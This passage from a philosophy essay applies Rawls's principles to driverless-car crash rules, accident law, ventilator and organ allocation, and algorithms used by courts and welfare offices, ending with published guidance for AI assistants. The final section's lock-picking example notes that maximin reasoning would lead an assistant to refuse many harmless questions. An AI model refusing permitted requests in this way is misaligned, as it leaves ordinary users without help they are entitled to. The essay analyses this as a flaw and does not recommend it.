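Keeling's argument supports using dilemmas, but not the way Leben uses them. Keeling borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right, and a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness without wanting people to calculate happiness before every act. Similarly, dilemmas can help engineers and philosophers work out what matters before they design a car, without supplying instructions for the car to follow. Leben's algorithm is a set of such instructions, and Keeling doubts that a car could carry them out, because it often won't be able to determine how many people are in danger, let alone how likely each one is to survive.

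An engineer's view supports him on this. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Children are harder to detect because they are smaller. Hölzer argues that the default in a crash should be braking rather than evasive action. With one passenger and four pedestrians, that rule gives the same result as Leben's without comparing survival chances.

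Brändle and Schmidt look for a middle way between Himmelreich and Keeling. They want to justify driving rules morally, starting from commitments that all reasonable citizens share and building the most plausible system from them. Although they call their approach Rawlsian, they set the original position aside. They think public justification does not require it, and that whether citizens of a particular society accept it is an open empirical question. They note that anyone who used it for cars would have to adapt it to the constitutional or legislative stage of Rawls's four-stage sequence. This does not support putting the five people in one crash behind a veil of ignorance.

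Finding out which commitments people share may also be harder than it seems. In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that most people want cars to save the larger group, even when a survey allows them to choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study they cite and thinks they reversed the figures. According to the study's supplementary data, 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and 17.9 per cent preferred to save more lives.

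### Four tests

Rawls left no checklist for deciding when a rule is enough like an institution for his reasoning to apply. But his reasons for treating the basic structure separately suggest four questions:

- **Is the rule public?** Rawls's answer to Nozick was that people can learn the rules in advance and plan around them. They cannot plan around a secret rule, however general it is.
- **Is it hard to avoid?** People are born into a society and cannot easily leave. Someone who dislikes the rules of a chess club can join another one.
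- **Does it last?** The inequalities that worried Rawls build up over years or generations, like the concentration of farmland in the valley.
- **Does it weigh heavily in people's life prospects?** This means what a typical person in some position can expect over a lifetime, which may change very little even if the rule kills somebody.

The answers are matters of degree:

| | Public? | Hard to avoid? | Lasting? | Weighty for life prospects? |
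|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One car's swerve** | No | Yes, for the people on the scene | No | Decisive for those people, negligible for anyone else |
| **One company's fleet software** | Only if the company publishes it | For pedestrians, yes; passengers can choose another company | Until the next update | Usually small; larger if the company dominates the roads |
| **A national crash regulation** | Yes | Yes | Usually for years | Small on average, but it concerns bodily safety |
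| **A hospital triage protocol** | Often known to staff but not to patients | Yes, in an emergency | Perhaps for years, though it may apply only in a shortage | Decisive for a few patients, small for most people |
| **A national organ-allocation score** | Perhaps, though few patients could follow the formula | Yes | Usually for years | Very large for people who need an organ |
| **A widely used AI assistant** | In part: a company can publish its guidance, but training also shapes behaviour | Usually not, unless an employer or public office relies on it | Until the next model, though the guidance may last longer | Depends on what people use it for |

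Fleet software is a borderline case. A company could publish its rule and promise not to change it for ten years, which would make it much more like a law. If the same company supplied nine cars in ten, pedestrians could hardly avoid the rule, though no legislature had approved it. Himmelreich thinks companies should democratise decisions that affect basic goods such as liberty, safety and opportunity, for example through government regulation or public deliberation. He also suggests letting passengers set some of a car's driving parameters, which would respect their autonomy but give pedestrians no say.

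A national crash regulation is the most institution-like of the road cases, but it may have little effect on life prospects. Suppose that in a country of 60 million people, one rule for whom a car should hit in a dilemma would save 30 more lives a year than another. Over 80 years, the better rule would lower the average person's chance of dying in such a crash by 1 in 25,000. If a lower speed limit in towns would save 600 lives a year, it would lower the average person's chance of dying on the road by 1 in 1,250 over the same period. A legislator concerned with life prospects would therefore spend more time on speed limits, crossings and left turns than on rules for dilemmas.

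### What accident law would take from Rawls

Even a rule that passes all four tests may not fall under the difference principle, because Rawls had other principles for institutions. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, makes this point about tort law, which allows people to sue for wrongful injuries. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana hold that Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should shape all of private law. Freeman agrees about commercial property and contracts, because they help to organise the economy, but disagrees about most personal injuries. A pedestrian disabled by a drunk driver loses some of her ability to move about, work and live as she chooses, and the wrong is the same whether she is a cleaner or a banker. Freeman therefore thinks Rawls's first principle, which protects the freedom and security of the person,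 is the better guide to liability.

Freeman lists traffic accidents among the injuries that belong under the first principle, but he thinks product liability fits better under the difference principle. A crash caused by faulty driving software seems to be both a traffic accident and a product liability case. One response is to treat whom a car may endanger and who pays afterwards as separate questions.

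The first principle is the natural guide to whom a car may endanger. It would forbid a rule that spared wealthy people first, since everyone has the same claim to security. But equal security doesn't give priority to the person with the lowest chance of survival, and it doesn't determine whether a car should brake or swerve when both choices will probably kill someone.

The difference principle has more bearing on who pays for injuries, which is an economic question. Suppose a law makes manufacturers compensate every pedestrian their cars injure, and this adds 20p to each fare. The law may improve the prospects of low-paid people if they mostly walk and are uninsured, but it may not if they depend on cheap rides to get to work.

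The amount of compensation raises a similar question. Freeman imagines a corporate manager who earns over $3.3 million a year and becomes paralysed at 45, losing more than $66 million in earnings over twenty years. Under the usual rule that compensation should cover the victim's full loss, a jury might award all of it. Freeman thinks reasonable limits on such awards would fit the difference principle better. He mentions the compensation fund for victims of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which capped the earnings it would replace at a level set by the top 2 per cent of earners.

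The difference principle still would not supply these rules one at a time. Freeman says Rawls applied it mainly to systems of rules in economic policy. A judge who tried to find the liability rule that most benefited the least advantaged would have to predict how each possible rule would interact with taxes, wages and insurance. Rawls thought courts would do this badly, which was one of his reasons for keeping the principle out of the constitution. An engineer trying to derive a crash rule from the principle would have the same difficulty.

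The difference principle is more relevant to driverless cars when the subject is jobs. Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish micro-ethics, which includes dilemmas on the road, from the macro-ethics of whole systems, and draw on Rawls for the second. The four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers they interviewed worried about their livelihoods and rejected the suggestion that their work was unsatisfying and not worth protecting. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Basic Structure of Society* (2022) applies Rawls's principles to truck and taxi drivers who could lose their work. If a driver of 50 loses a job that pays £30,000 a year and then earns £20,000 a year until he retires at 67, he is £170,000 worse off. The difference principle was made for this kind of loss, which governments can address through taxes, benefits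 and training.

### Health systems and the last ventilator

Rawls postponed discussing special health care, and the American philosopher Norman Daniels took it up in *Just Health Care* (1985). Daniels relied on fair equality of opportunity instead of the difference principle. Illness and disability narrow the range of lives open to a person. Someone who loses her sight at 20 cannot become a pilot, and a child with untreated asthma may miss so much school that he fails his exams. Health care keeps people close to normal functioning, which protects their share of the opportunities their society offers. So a society that owes its citizens fair opportunity also owes them access to health care.

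This tells legislators quite a lot about a health system. They should make sure that poor people can see a doctor, for instance, and they should probably pay for asthma treatment before cosmetic surgery. But it does not rank two patients who need the same ventilator, because either of them will lose every opportunity by dying. Suppose one patient has a 0.7 chance of surviving with the ventilator, the other has a 0.3 chance, and neither can survive without it. A hospital could adopt any of these rules:

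| Rule | First patient's chance of survival | Second patient's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient more likely to survive | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Toss a coin | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Hold a lottery weighted 7 to 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

A principle of fair opportunity does not clearly rule out any of them. Daniels called the conflict between fair chances and best outcomes an unsolved problem of rationing. Because reasonable people disagree about such problems, he and James Sabin turned to the procedure for setting limits. They argued that health organisations should publish their reasons, rely on reasons people can recognise as relevant, allow appeals and make sure that someone enforces these requirements. A machine at the bedside could follow a protocol that a hospital had adopted this way, but it could not meet these conditions alone.

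Age shows why it matters whether a rule lasts. In a single decision, a doctor who prefers a 25-year-old to a 65-year-old favours one person at another's expense. But a lasting rule applies to the same people when they are young and, if they live long enough, when they are old. In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), Daniels argued that people planning for a whole life, without knowing their age, might prudently accept less care in late old age in return for more care earlier. A lasting age rule can therefore benefit and burden the same person at different times, unlike a rule that favours one race or sex. The argument is weaker for a protocol that a hospital introduces today, because patients who are already old did not benefit from it when they were young.

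An organ-allocation score comes closer to being an institution than one hospital's protocol does. A patient usually cannot switch to another national system, and small details in the formula can affect everyone on the waiting list. Imagine a score that counts how many years of life a patient would gain from a transplant, but looks only five years ahead:

| | Years of life with a transplant | Years without one | Actual gain | Gain the score counts |
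|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient aged 25** | 40 | 3 | 37 | 2 |
| **Patient aged 65** | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The older patient gets the organ, although the younger one would gain 30 more years from it. Looking only five years ahead is a policy choice. There could be a good reason for it, such as the difficulty of predicting survival any further, but people who did not know their age or health could usefully discuss it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, says that organ allocation algorithms have put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, ahead of other considerations. In his view, this large shift in medical ethics happened with little public awareness or debate.

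The difference principle would still be an odd guide to the formula because, as in Harsanyi's antibiotic example, it would apply to the prospects of income classes, not those of the sickest patients. Of Rawls's three tools, the veil of ignorance is the most useful here.

### Algorithms inside institutions

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that the basic structure consists of people and technology working together. Courts, public agencies and banks use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare, housing and loans. Gabriel thinks both of Rawls's main reasons for applying principles of justice to an institution also apply to these systems, because the systems affect whether inequalities build up over time and deeply affect people's prospects.

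Credit scoring is a good example of both. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that an engineer can study a bridge without changing it, while a credit score can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a low score raises the interest on a £10,000 loan from 5 to 20 per cent. The borrower owes £2,000 interest in the first year instead of £500, so she is more likely to default, which would lower her score further.

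Gabriel concludes that organisations should test such systems before using them and explain in non-technical language how they perform. A company's private goals would not be enough to justify these systems. Gabriel also asks whether a system does as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could. This is a demanding standard, and designers who applied it to each system separately would run into Franke's problem.

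Gabriel is more cautious about systems outside the main institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems influence what people believe and want, so they probably have deep effects. But he finds it less clear that they help maintain fair background conditions, and he calls the case for extending the principles to them somewhat inconclusive. Such systems would still have to be compatible with justice. Gabriel notes that Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure but still wanted them organised so that citizens could have fair political influence.

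Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks people make a different category error when they ask whether an algorithm is fair while ignoring the organisation that uses it. They resemble Ryle's visitor, who looks for the University among its buildings, because fairness depends on how the whole organisation works. Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the officials who set goals, the software, the staff who handle individual cases and the people whose cases they decide.

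A study he cites from Kentucky shows why this matters. When courts there began using risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but not because the scores were more biased than judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing many more people, while judges in racially mixed urban counties changed less. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

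| | White defendants | Black defendants | Increase in the release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rural courts** | 800 | 200 | 20 percentage points |
| **Urban courts** | 200 | 800 | 5 percentage points |

Within each kind of court, both groups benefit equally. But overall, the release rate rises by 17 percentage points for white defendants and by 8 for Black defendants, a gap nobody could discover by examining the software.

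Narayanan also criticises the hiring industry, where companies advertise that their software has passed tests for bias but do not let outsiders check whether it predicts good work. One tool for assessing video interviews gave a candidate a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool whose scores are equally arbitrary for every group can pass a test for bias and still treat all applicants badly.

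The comparison between software and law therefore needs a qualification, because a rule in a machine may lack the courts, lawyers and appeals that come with a law, and people may be unable to change it by voting. Narayanan attributes many of the harms from automated decisions to the lack of such protections. In the Netherlands, an automated system led to false accusations of welfare fraud, and the scandal forced the government to resign in 2021. For a car, any appeal has to come after the crash, when the injured person or her family can sue the company.

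*Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* (Schultz 2026) makes a more sweeping objection. For Rawls, justice requires treating people as free, which means regarding them as able to choose and revise their aims and to make valid claims of their own. Schultz argues that an algorithm cannot do this, because when it gives a defendant a 75 per cent chance of fleeing, it treats her as something to predict. But this argument seems to rule out too much, including state pension schemes, which depend on predictions of how long people will live. Using a life-expectancy table doesn't involve regarding anyone as free either. Schultz's worry is more convincing when a court gives no reason for refusing bail except the number, because the defendant then has no argument to respond to.

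### Guidance for AI assistants

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, includes reasoning at the level of policies. Claude usually cannot verify who is writing to it, so the constitution suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and asking what way of responding would be best overall. It also notes that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so mistakes compound. It briefly mentions the veil of ignorance and the golden rule among several ideals that may help Claude's ethical judgment.

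Suppose that 10,000 people ask an assistant how to open a jammed lock. All but ten are locked out of their own homes, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from the answer. The other ten are burglars, who would each use it to do 100 units of harm. Answering produces 9,990 units of benefit and 1,000 of harm, so a policy of answering is better overall. If each burglar did 10,000 units of harm, refusing would be better. Adding up the effects on everyone in this way is close to Harsanyi's equal-chance reasoning. Under maximin, the assistant would refuse in both cases, because being burgled is worse than being locked out. It would also have to refuse many other harmless questions.

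OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and models ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what those people value. None of the five is a principle for distributing benefits among people. A veil of ignorance would fit more naturally into OpenAI's own decisions about the limits within which its models serve users. Weidinger and colleagues used the veil in much this way in their experiments, where people chose the principle for an assistant to follow.

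Whether an assistant works like an institution depends on where people use it. Someone planning a birthday party can ignore its advice or try a competitor. If a welfare office used the same model to decide claims, an applicant could not avoid it, and its mistakes could leave her without money for rent. By Gabriel's reasoning, the model would then help run part of the basic structure. Both the welfare office and the company that trained the model would have to justify its rules to the people who depend on them.
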